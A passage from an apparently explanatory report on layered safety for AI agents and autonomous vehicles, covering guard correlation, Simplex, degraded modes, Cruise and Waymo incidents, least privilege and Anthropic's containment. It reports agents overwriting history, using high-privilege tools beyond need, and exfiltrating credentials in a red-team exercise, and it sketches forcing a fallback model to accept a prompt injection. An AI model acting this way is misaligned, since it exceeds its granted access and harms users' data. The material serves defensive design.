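| 0.36 (same family) | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| 1 (always together) | 10% | 5% |

Two guards from the same family that each miss 5% do better than two guards from different families that each miss 10%. A developer who has to choose should usually choose the more accurate guard and treat using a different family as a smaller extra benefit.

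Agreement between two models is weak evidence that their answer is correct. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging other models' answers overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks as correct the wrong answers it would also have given. Gorbett and colleagues expect errors to correlate even more when one model judges another's output than when both judge fixed claims.

Some of auto mode's misses fit this pattern. Both the agent and the classifier treated "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared history. In LOPA terms, the classifier was not independent of the initiating event. Anthropic's 17% includes this effect because agents chose the sampled actions themselves, but the 11% for planted commands does not, because experimenters chose those. Developers should therefore test a guard on mistakes made by the agent it will guard.

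Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to look for shared errors when nobody knows the right answers. Each model judges a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. The test gives only a minimum for shared errors, because two models that accept the false claim and reject the true one look the same as two models that are right. It is much more useful for guards that contradict themselves than for consistent ones.

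### The case for guards outside the model

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on critical systems, think AI developers put too much effort into the model and too little into the system around it. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), they recommend aiming for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI".

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) start from *assurance*, the work of justifying a claim that a system will cause a given harm no more than, say, once in a million uses. They argue that testing alone cannot justify such a claim. Engineers of aircraft software also rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the software works, and nobody understands a large learned model that well. Developers can train away some harmful outputs, but many rare defects remain. Bloomfield and Rushby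 conclude that aligning opaque models, or training them to act as people intend, is "an intractable problem".

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) would treat the model as an untrusted black box and check it from outside. In a self-driving car, the first guard might need AI to recognise other vehicles. A simpler or different system would check that guard, and the last guard would be conventional software that engineers can fully assure. The whole system could then be dependable even though the model is not. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that the safety frameworks they examined mention no such architecture and instead rely on weak tests and on adjusting the model itself, which they compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

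The comparison fits the instruction that PocketOS's agent ignored, since the agent was supposed to enforce the rule against itself. The intractability claim is harder to judge. It is wrong if it means that training does not make models safer, but the evidence on rare defects supports it if it means that nobody can currently show by training and testing that a model fails less than once in a million uses. The claim comes from a two-page position paper that offers little argument for it, and methods for understanding models could improve.

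External guards also depend on correct requirements, since even a perfectly reliable guard would enforce a faulty one. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. The software-related accidents came from faulty or missing requirements, as in the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

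### When the guard needs AI too

Conventional software often cannot distinguish good results from bad ones in open-ended work. A program can check that a robot arm stays below a speed limit, but not whether a medical summary omits an important fact. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that when AI provides a system's main function, checking it will probably involve more AI. They want the checker to differ from the model it checks and to be demonstrably more reliable.

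These two demands conflict to some extent, because more accurate models share more of their errors, as Kim and colleagues found. Reliability is also hard to demonstrate, since the guard is a learned model with its own rare defects. An AI guard can be a useful layer, but it cannot provide the strong assurance that Bloomfield and Rushby wanted from the last layer.

Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by giving the guard a simpler task. For example, conventional software can reliably hold every volume deletion for 48 hours without having to judge whether the user would want it. This works when the dangerous actions are few and can be reversed during the delay, but not for advice that a patient follows at once.

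### Training as another layer

Training can also provide part of a system's safety. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that "both perspectives have merit" and describe a range between them, depending on how much an engineer relies on the model's own good behaviour. Suppose training reduces an agent's harmful attempts from 50 in 10,000 actions to 5. If the guard misses the same fraction as before, harm also falls by nine-tenths. But training may remove mainly the obvious mistakes and leave the subtle ones, which will raise the guard's miss rate. Engineers should therefore measure the miss rate again after each change to the model.

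Combining several training methods may add little protection if the same conditions can defeat them all. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three relatively cheap techniques train a model on human ratings, another AI's ratings, or supervision from a weaker model. Five of the seven conditions could defeat all three, including one in which a model behaves well in training but differently afterwards. Dung and Mai based the comparison on argument rather than experiment, and they call it exploratory.

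They recommend prioritizing techniques that fail under different conditions, even if each is less reliable. Whether to follow this advice or the earlier advice to choose the more accurate guard depends on how much the existing layers have in common. At a correlation of 0.36, two AI guards that each miss 10% of harmful deletions both miss 4.2% of them. If staff notice the loss in time in only seven cases out of ten, a waiting period is a much less reliable barrier than either guard. Adding one would still reduce the 4.2% to about 1.3%, provided that staff notice a missing database just as often when the guards have misread the request.

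## Safe states and degraded operation

A waiting period works for a database because nothing gets worse while the deletion is pending, but a moving car keeps rolling if its software stops issuing commands. Designers therefore have to plan what the car will do when they can no longer rely on some part of it. They can give a system a *safe state*, a condition it can enter and stay in without causing harm, such as a lift stopping at the nearest floor and opening its doors. They can also give it a *degraded mode*, which is planned operation with reduced function after a fault or loss of confidence, such as a car driving at half speed because one camera is dirty.

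### Five steps of graceful degradation

*Graceful degradation* means losing function in planned stages instead of all at once. Suppose the camera on a delivery robot fogs up. A planned response has five steps:

1. *Detect*: the software registers that the image has lost contrast, or that the camera and the radar disagree about what is ahead.
2. *Decide*: it selects a response that suits the place, such as walking pace on an empty pavement or a full stop beside a school.
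3. *Switch*: it transfers control to the slower mode in time and without a dangerous jolt.
4. *Hold*: the robot stays in that mode, for hours if necessary, without needing help.
5. *Recover*: the robot returns to normal speed once the camera is clear, or a person collects it.

Failures in learned components are hard to detect because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Comparing readings from two different sensors, or checking whether the robot is moving as commanded, is often more informative than the model's confidence.

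A system can fail to hold a safe state when it can no longer detect the reason for it. In November 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, issued a recall over how its cars respond to people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall came after a collision in which a car had followed a police officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A car that has stopped for a person needs a rule for what to do when it loses sight of them, because they may still be there.

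### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* is a standard design for the switch. It pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers can. Engineers originally proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating controllers while a system was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has three parts:

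- The *complex controller* performs well but comes with no guarantee of safety. It may be a neural network, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that it may even be a human pilot.
- The *safety controller* does much less, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe.
- The *monitor* tracks the state of the system and decides which controller is in charge.

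The safety controller only has to be a simple, verified way of keeping the system safe or making it safe again, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains. It does not have to do the complex controller's job. For example, a controller that can only brake in a straight line may be a good backup in an automated taxi, even though it could not drive the taxi itself.

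Engineers therefore have to verify the safety controller, the monitor and the switch, but not the learned model, much as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for guards. The safety guarantee still depends on what the monitor can measure. If the monitor relies on a learned detector that misses a pedestrian, the monitor registers a clear road and does not switch to the safety controller.

Some good backup controllers are also too complicated to verify in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced advance verification with checks made while the system runs, and proved that the resulting architecture is safe. In one case study, neural networks flying groups of F-16 aircraft occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture prevented collisions.

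### When the switch has to happen

The monitor must transfer control while the safety controller can still recover. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls designing this switching rule the key challenge in Simplex.

Take a car travelling at *v* = 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The brakes take effect after a delay of *t* = 0.5 s and then slow the car at *a* = 5 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

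*vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 5) = 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 m.

If the monitor switches when the obstacle is 25 m away, the car travels 7.5 m before the brakes take effect and has 17.5 m left to brake. It hits the obstacle at √(15² − 2 × 5 × 17.5), or about 7 m/s.

Switching at exactly 30 m would be too late in practice. If the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 s, the car can travel another 1.5 m before the next check. Adding this 1.5 m, 1 m for measurement error and a 2 m gap at the end raises the threshold to 34.5 m. The complex controller might also be accelerating the car at 3 m/s² until the brakes take effect. Then the car covers about 9.5 m in the first 0.6 s, reaches 16.8 m/s and needs another 28.2 m to stop. With the same margins for measurement error and the final gap, the monitor has to switch at about 41 m.

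The braking rate is an assumption too. If a slippery road halves it to 2.5 m/s², even the basic stopping distance rises from 30 m to 52.5 m. But if the designer assumes the worst road everywhere, the car will brake for harmless objects far ahead, to the detriment of its passengers and the drivers behind it.

Because obstacles also move, the vehicle design in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* computes every position the car and other vehicles could reach in the near future. The monitor switches if the car's possible positions overlap an obstacle or another vehicle's possible positions.

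The system also needs a rule for returning to normal operation. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the safety controller in the original Simplex design keeps control permanently once it takes over. The paper's own design can return control to the neural network and retrain it using what happened. If the thresholds for leaving and returning to normal operation were the same, a car near the limit could switch back and forth many times a minute. A designer could prevent this by switching to the safety controller at 41 m but returning control only after 60 m of road has stayed clear for several seconds.

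### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

The safety controller in these examples brakes on the assumption that a stopped car is safe. Three cases involving driverless taxis show how much the safety of stopping depends on the situation.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her roughly 20 feet (6 metres).

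The car was moving to what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman points out that the term means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the one with the lowest risk. In its recall filing with NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, Cruise explained that its software chose whether to pull over or stay put based on the other road users involved, the point of impact and the apparent severity. Here the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over after a light side impact clears the lane, but it was the wrong choice with a person under the car. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit, stating in its order that the manoeuvre "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury" (quoted in the law firm's report released by Cruise, 2024).

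The technical investigation found no failed hardware or software. Koopman treats the crash as a *functional insufficiency*, in which a system works as designed, but the design is inadequate for the situation.

A different degraded mode limited the harm. One of the car's wheels spun against the trapped pedestrian, and the software detected that the car was not moving as commanded. It entered the degraded mode 5.8 seconds after the impact and gradually slowed the car to a stop over another three seconds. Without this mode, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The mode worked even though the software never detected that a person was under the car, because the abnormal motion triggered it. The Therac-25's later safety circuit had a similar advantage because it measured the radiation directly.

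Remote staff connected to the Cruise car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, and that someone must establish where every vulnerable road user is before it moves. A few seconds' delay would have inconvenienced other drivers very little. He suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to pull over immediately because the public had criticized them for blocking traffic.

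NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and stated that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary. That would have been right in this crash, but remaining stationary is not always safe. For example, a car that stops on a railway crossing after a minor collision should move if it can.

### Hundreds of cars waiting for help

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

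Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area. They had no notable trouble in the first hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests began to rise well above their usual level, and some cars waited at dark intersections for answers. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. It counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer during the day. In more than 96% of them, the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

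Waiting for remote confirmation is a reasonable safe state for one car at a dark traffic signal, but it fails when many cars need the same few staff. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, cars wait only briefly. If 25 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 waiting cars are blocking the road, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to answer.

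This is a common-cause failure of the fallback. A company that plans its remote staffing around separate incidents assumes that its cars will rarely need help at the same time, but in a power cut many of them need it at once. The outage also affected Waymo's own facilities, so the company had started recalling some cars to the depot at about 3 p.m.

Some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University. That is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. Philip Koopman, who wrote the Cruise analysis, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars themselves.

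The delays also affected emergency crews. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders. Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that, according to city officials, people had to move more than 60 cars manually. A deputy fire chief described a firefighter having to deal with a Waymo encroaching on an emergency scene.

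Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there do not need to send a request before crossing. These changes should prevent the backlog, but partly by removing a check that Waymo had introduced out of caution. Whether that makes the cars safer overall depends on how often the remote staff caught real mistakes, which Waymo has not reported.

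### Closed lanes on the freeway

A car in difficulty can often slow down and stop on a city street, but on a freeway a stopped car may be hit from behind, and a car that avoids one hazard may enter a worse one. Waymo reported a defect of this kind in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), in which a car that detected a flooded lane on a faster road might slow down without stopping, even when it might be unable to get through the water.

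NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 events in April and May 2026 in which Waymo cars drove into construction zones. Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed the Bay Area events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

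A car that does not recognise a construction zone will not enter a degraded mode in response to it, so Waymo had to impose one on its whole fleet by restricting freeway driving in May. It began updating the software on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June. The update improved recognition of work zones and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one.

The recovery did not last. Drawing on the recall documents, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Highway 280, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*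 (Associated Press, 2026).

California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. In a statement to KQED, quoted in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV called "recurring incursions" into active construction zones an imminent hazard. Waymo then withdrew its driverless cars from freeways in other states but kept operating them on city streets.

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and says that nobody was hurt, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV's description seems more accurate, since the same kind of event happened at least 11 times after Waymo deployed a remedy. Without the number of freeway trips, though, nobody outside the company can tell whether the remedy reduced the rate of these events.

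The surface-street restriction is a degraded mode that suits the fault, because a car kept off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane. But it also moves trips to streets with more pedestrians and cyclists, so it reduces total risk only if the cars handle those streets better than freeway work zones. Recovery is again the hard step. Before letting the cars back on freeways, the DMV wants proof that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. As of late November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

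### Degraded modes for software agents

An AI agent can also lose function in stages. If a coding agent's credentials are repeatedly rejected, or the guard that checks its commands stops responding, the agent can drop to *propose-only* operation, in which it can draft changes but a person has to apply them, as with Railway's built-in agent. In *read-only* operation, it can search files and examine logs but cannot change anything. Both modes preserve much of the agent's usefulness, provided that software outside the agent enforces them.

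Read-only operation protects data from damage but not from disclosure. An agent that can read customer records and send messages can still leak those records. To prevent a loss such as L-3 in the PocketOS analysis, in which renters' personal data reach the wrong people, the degraded mode would also have to block outgoing messages.

Another option is a simpler fallback, such as a fixed script that handles the most common requests and refuses the rest. A company may instead send all requests to a smaller model when its main one is unavailable. This resembles Simplex, but the safety controller in Simplex is more trustworthy because it does less, whereas a smaller model with the same tasks and tools is usually less capable and no better verified. The company should therefore reduce the agent's access when it switches models.

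The agent can also hand the task to a person, as Claude Code's auto mode does after repeated blocks. The person needs to know what the agent has done, what it was about to do and which operations are still running. Learning this takes time, which limits where a handover can work. A driver who needs ten seconds to understand the scene travels 150 metres at 15 m/s before taking useful control. A paused coding task can usually wait until morning. But if one outage stopped all the agents at a company with 1,000 agents and three engineers on call, the company could face a backlog like Waymo's.

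The counterpart of stopping distance for a software agent is the time before a mistake becomes permanent. If that time is *W*, a fallback that repairs mistakes works only when

*t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(repair) < *W*.

If staff take 30 hours to notice a deletion, two hours to decide what to do and one hour to restore the data, a 48-hour waiting period is long enough. If the deletion is immediate and permanent, *W* is zero and no repair can be fast enough, so the agent has to enter the degraded mode before it sends the request.

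### Why stopping midway can do damage

Halting an agent does not always put the system in a safe state, because it can leave a task half done. Suppose an agent is replacing the password that a booking program uses to reach its database. It first changes the password in the database and then enters the new one in the program. Completing both steps would be harmless, but if a guard stops the agent between them, the program still has the old password and nobody can make a booking.

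Databases deal with this problem through *transactions*, groups of changes that take effect all together or not at all. If the power fails halfway through a transfer between two accounts, the database undoes the first half when it restarts. But a transaction normally covers only one database, while an agent's task may involve a database, a payment company and an email service that share no such mechanism.

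A designer can often arrange the steps so that every stopping point is acceptable. In the password example, the agent could add a second valid password, give it to the booking program, test the connection and only then remove the old one. If the agent halts at any point, at least one password still works. However, both passwords are valid for a while, and an interrupted task may leave the old one in place for months, which is a security risk.

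Restarting can also cause harm. Suppose an agent charges a customer €200 and stops before it records the payment. When it resumes, it finds no record and charges the customer again. Engineers prevent this by making steps *idempotent*, meaning that repeating a step has the same effect as doing it once. For instance, the agent could attach a unique number to each charge, and the payment company could ignore a second request with the same number.

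An emergency stop for agents needs two settings. If the current action is harmful, such as deleting the wrong files, the stop should take effect immediately. If the danger is only in what the agent might do next, it is often better to let the agent finish the current group of steps and stop at the next safe point. The second setting works only if someone has marked the safe points in advance.

### What makes an action reversible

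*Rollback* means returning a system to an earlier saved state. It needs a restoration procedure that staff have tried before and a copy that the harmful action cannot reach, unlike PocketOS's backups.

Even a perfect rollback discards good changes along with bad ones. If a company saves its bookings once an hour and takes 60 new bookings an hour, restoring the latest copy loses 30 on average and as many as 60. A rollback may also leave the company's systems inconsistent with each other. For example, the booking system may have no record of a reservation that the payment company has already charged for.

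Effects outside the system are harder to undo. Once someone has read a confidential email, the disclosure cannot be reversed. A company can refund a mistaken charge, but the customer may already have missed a rent payment because of it. Engineers call a repair like this refund a *compensating action* because it offsets the harm without restoring the original state.

Whether an action can be reversed therefore depends on the circumstances as well as the command. Deleting a file is easy to reverse if version control has a copy, but impossible if the agent has just created the file and nobody saved a copy. Restarting a server is routine at night but may be harmful while customers are making payments. A guard that permits actions because it classifies them as reversible, as OpenAI's Codex sometimes did, needs information that a list of dangerous commands does not contain, such as which copies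 exist and who relies on the result.

### Fail-safe and fail-secure

When the power fails, a *fail-safe* electric door lock unlocks so that people can escape a fire, while a *fail-secure* one stays locked so that a thief cannot get in by cutting the power. A safety engineer who considers only fires and a security engineer who considers only thieves will choose different locks, and each will consider the other's choice defective.

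Many buildings avoid the conflict by using a door that stays locked from the outside but opens from the inside with a push bar, even without power. This works because the people escaping and the thief are on different sides of the door. In a prison fire, the people who need to escape include those the lock is meant to hold, so the designer has to accept some of one risk to reduce the other.

The same choice arises whenever software cannot complete a check.

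| Failure | If the system opens or continues | If the system locks or stops |
|---|---|---|
| A door lock loses power | People can escape, and a thief can enter | The thief stays out, and people may be trapped |
| A hospital's login service fails | Doctors can read patient records, and so can an intruder | The records stay private, and a doctor may miss an allergy |
| An agent's guard stops responding | Work continues with no check on harmful actions | Harmful actions are blocked, and so are urgent repairs |
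| A driverless car loses contact with its operator | The car continues without supervision | The car may stop in front of an ambulance |

Software designers look for ways to serve both safety and security by restricting some uses of a system and leaving others open, as with a door that is locked from the outside but opens from the inside. A hospital can give each ward an emergency account that works without the login service, shows only current patients' records and keeps a log that someone reviews the next day. An intruder could still misuse the account, but would get less data and leave a trace. A designer can also let anyone in a laboratory press a robot's stop button, but allow only authorised staff to restart it.

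### Attackers who trigger a degraded mode

A safety engineer may accept a weak fallback because the system will rarely use it. Suppose a degraded mode runs during 0.1% of requests and makes a harmful mistake in 5% of those. Its contribution to the overall failure rate is

0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005,

or one harmful mistake in 20,000 requests. An attacker who can trigger the mode at will changes the first number to 1, and then one request in 20 causes harm.

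Attackers could once force web browsers to fall back to weaker encryption. When a browser could not establish a connection using a recent encryption protocol, it tried again with older ones so that people could still reach outdated servers. In 2014, Google researchers described an attack called POODLE, in which someone on the network disrupts the first attempts so that the browser falls back to SSL 3.0, a protocol from the 1990s. The attacker then exploits a flaw in SSL 3.0 to read parts of the encrypted traffic. Browser makers responded by removing support for SSL 3.0, which cut off the few servers that still needed it.

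Driverless taxis can be exploited similarly. Anyone can make one stop by standing in front of it, and a group could block a street by stopping several at once. Waymo's remedy for power cuts creates a different target, because a person who could falsely mark part of a city as blacked out might make the cars there stop requesting confirmation at signals they could not interpret. Waymo therefore has to protect the outage message as carefully as a command to drive.

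An attacker could flood the main model behind a company's AI agent with requests until the software switches to a smaller model, and then send the smaller model a prompt injection that the main model would have resisted. The company can make the switch harder to force by limiting the number of requests from any one source. It can also ensure that no degraded mode has access that the normal mode lacks. If the smaller model can only propose changes, and a person who understands them must apply each one, the attacker can delay the company's work but cannot delete its data without also deceiving that person.

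## Security controls when there is no attacker

Many controls that security engineers built against intruders restrict what a component can do, whatever causes its behavior. For example, allowing a fallback model only to propose changes limits a malfunctioning model just as well as a hijacked one.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight design principles for shared computers. One is *least privilege*, which means giving each program and user only the access the job requires. Their subject was security, but their main argument for this principle was that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". They added that when fewer programs have powerful access, those programs can interact in fewer ways, so unintended uses of that access are less likely.

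Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *fail-safe defaults* helps against accidents as well as attacks. A system that follows it refuses every request that no rule permits. If an administrator forgets to permit something, a user is refused and complains. If the system instead permits everything except a list of exceptions, a forgotten exception leaves something exposed, and normal work may never reveal the mistake. A coding agent's deny rules work this second way, which is one reason they miss commands their author did not think of.

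### Expected loss and blast radius

The expected loss from one task is

expected loss = *p* × *D*,

where *p* is the chance that the component does something harmful and *D* is the average damage when it does. Training and guards mainly reduce *p*, while least privilege mainly reduces *D*. The *blast radius* is the most damage a component could do with the access it has, so it is an upper limit on *D* and not an estimate of it.

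Suppose a firm hosts databases for 40 clients, and losing one database costs €10,000. Its maintenance agent performs 20,000 tasks a year and issues a harmful command in one task out of 10,000. Nine-tenths of these commands destroy only the database the agent is working on, and the other tenth destroy everything the agent's credential can reach. The firm can give the agent one credential for all the databases, or a separate credential for each task, limited to the database for that task.

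| | One credential for all 40 databases | A credential for one database |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful commands a year | 2 | 2 |
| Blast radius | €400,000 | €10,000 |
| Average damage per harmful command | 0.9 × €10,000 + 0.1 × €400,000 = €49,000 | €10,000 |
| Expected loss a year | €98,000 | €20,000 |

The narrower credential does not change *p*. It reduces the blast radius by a factor of 40 but the expected loss by a factor of only about 5, because most of the mistakes were small even with the broader credential.

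A guard that catches 83% of harmful commands, as auto mode did in Anthropic's sample, would reduce the average loss slightly more than narrowing the credential would. If the guard misses large and small mistakes equally often, the expected loss with the broad credential falls to about €17,000 a year. But the agent would still destroy all 40 databases about once every 29 years. The narrow credential prevents this, provided the agent has no other way to reach them. A firm that could not survive a €400,000 loss should therefore narrow the credential first. With both controls, the expected loss is €3,400 a year.

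The calculation is only as accurate as the firm's knowledge of what the agent can reach. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) derives the blast radius from an agent's effective capabilities and notes that a warning in the prompt does not remove any of them. Those capabilities include any credential the agent can find, such as the stray token at PocketOS.

### Access that the task does not need

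Most agents have far more access than their current task requires. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent can typically use all its tools, even those the task doesn't need. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) describes agents such as OpenClaw, which people install on their own computers. These agents run with all the privileges of the person who starts them and have no internal boundaries to contain a fault in one part.

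*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. Its user asks for a summary of the open issues in one project, which takes two read-only tools. But a common type of GitHub token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can access. The paper also cites an analysis of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more privileges than they needed.

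Unneeded access matters more because agents can use it even when a task doesn't require it. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in 544 simulated scenarios with no attacker. Each scenario offered three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which could complete the task. Six of the 11 models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 had the lowest rates, all under 10%.

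The models turned to high-privilege tools more often after low-privilege ones failed. The researchers made the low-privilege tools fail with temporary problems, such as connection errors. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in five scenarios, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Telling the models to prefer low privileges helped only partly once tools began to fail. The test is strict, since a human administrator might also try something stronger after two failures, and newer models may do better. But the pattern means that *p* is not fully independent of access, because removing a powerful tool also prevents a model from turning to it when a weaker one fails.

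Least privilege is difficult to apply to an agent because the permissions it needs change with its task. After summarising the issues, the same assistant may have to repair a failing build, which requires permission to change code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends tying permissions to the current task instead of to the agent's permanent identity.

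Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent start with little access and be able to request more, up to a limit its owner has set. Each addition expires after a set time and uses up part of a budget, perhaps 1 unit for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The agent can see these amounts when it plans, so it can choose a route that uses less of the budget or give back access it no longer needs. They have not yet tested the idea, and whether agents would use the amounts sensibly is an open question.

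The scheme also raises the price as an agent approaches a forbidden combination of three capabilities: reading untrusted content, holding sensitive data, and being able to send data out or change things. Having one multiplies the price by 1.5, having two multiplies it by 3, and the system refuses to allow all three. This rule suits prompt injection, which needs all three, but an accidental leak needs only sensitive data and a way to send it out. The rule would have raised the price for the calendar agent that emailed a medical appointment to colleagues, but would not have stopped it.

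### Sandboxes, test environments and outgoing traffic

A *sandbox* is an enclosed environment in which a program can reach only the files, devices and network addresses that its owner has made available. It restricts what a command can affect, unlike a rule that matches the command's text. If an agent in a sandbox tries to delete every file on the computer, it deletes only those inside. The sandbox does not protect the files inside it, so a company that keeps its only copy of a file there can still lose it.

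In its guidance on building resilient systems, Google recommends barriers that constrain both attackers and accidental failures, like the compartments that keep a damaged ship afloat. Google divides its own systems by role, location and time. For example, if one program handles photos and another handles text chats, each should run under its own identity, even when the same team maintains both, so that an error in the photo program cannot affect the chats. Too many compartments create a maintenance burden, because every legitimate connection between them needs a rule.

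Separating test systems from production protects against a particularly common accident, running the right command in the wrong place. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's book on secure and reliable systems, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues recommend a test environment with its own credentials, so that a badly written test cannot overwrite live data. The credentials matter more than the name, because an environment called "staging" is not separate if commands sent from it can still change production.

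Such boundaries also weaken over time. In 2026, for instance, misconfigured test environments gave several companies' models access to real systems. Google recommends regularly attempting operations that a boundary should block and confirming that they fail.

Limits on outgoing network traffic contain mistakes that would otherwise have effects outside the company. Suppose an agent is testing a newsletter program on a copy of the customer database that still contains real email addresses. If the test environment blocks all outgoing traffic by default, the agent can run the program repeatedly without sending any emails. If the environment permits traffic to the company's mail service, the limit does not stop the emails.

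### How Anthropic contains its agents

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, also divides risk into likelihood and damage. Better training and safeguards have made Claude fail less often, but the damage a failure could do, or its blast radius, keeps growing as Claude becomes more capable and gets more access. By May, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. In April, it held back the model Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the blast radius too large.

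Anthropic concludes that developers should limit what an agent can reach before trying to shape how it behaves. Its three main products use different kinds of isolation.

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What the code can reach |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A container (an isolated space for running programs) on Anthropic's servers | Temporary files, but nothing on the user's computer |
| Claude Code | A sandbox on the user's computer | It can read files but write only in the project folder, with no network access by default |
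| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer inside the user's own | Folders the user has selected, while stored passwords stay outside |

The choice between the last two depends on the user. Developers who use Claude Code can usually judge whether a command is dangerous, so Anthropic lets them approve exceptions. Cowork is for office workers, many of whom cannot read such commands, so its boundary does not depend on their approval. Cowork users can also guard against accidental deletion by sharing a folder in a mode that lets Claude read and write files but not delete them.

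Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%, because actions inside it rarely need approval. This figure doesn't measure accidents, though people may read the remaining requests more carefully because there are fewer of them.

Anthropic also describes several mistakes:

- Claude Code processed some settings from a project folder before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Three reported vulnerabilities depended on this, and Anthropic now delays the processing until after the user agrees.
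- In an internal exercise, a tester persuaded an employee to give Claude a harmful prompt that looked like routine work. Over 25 runs, Claude sent credentials out of the company 24 times. It had no reason for suspicion, because the instruction came from its own user.
- An outside researcher showed that files could leave Cowork through an internet address that Anthropic had deliberately allowed. In Anthropic's words, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated."
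- Cowork's virtual machine kept out the monitoring software that companies install on employees' computers. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but they cannot watch events live.

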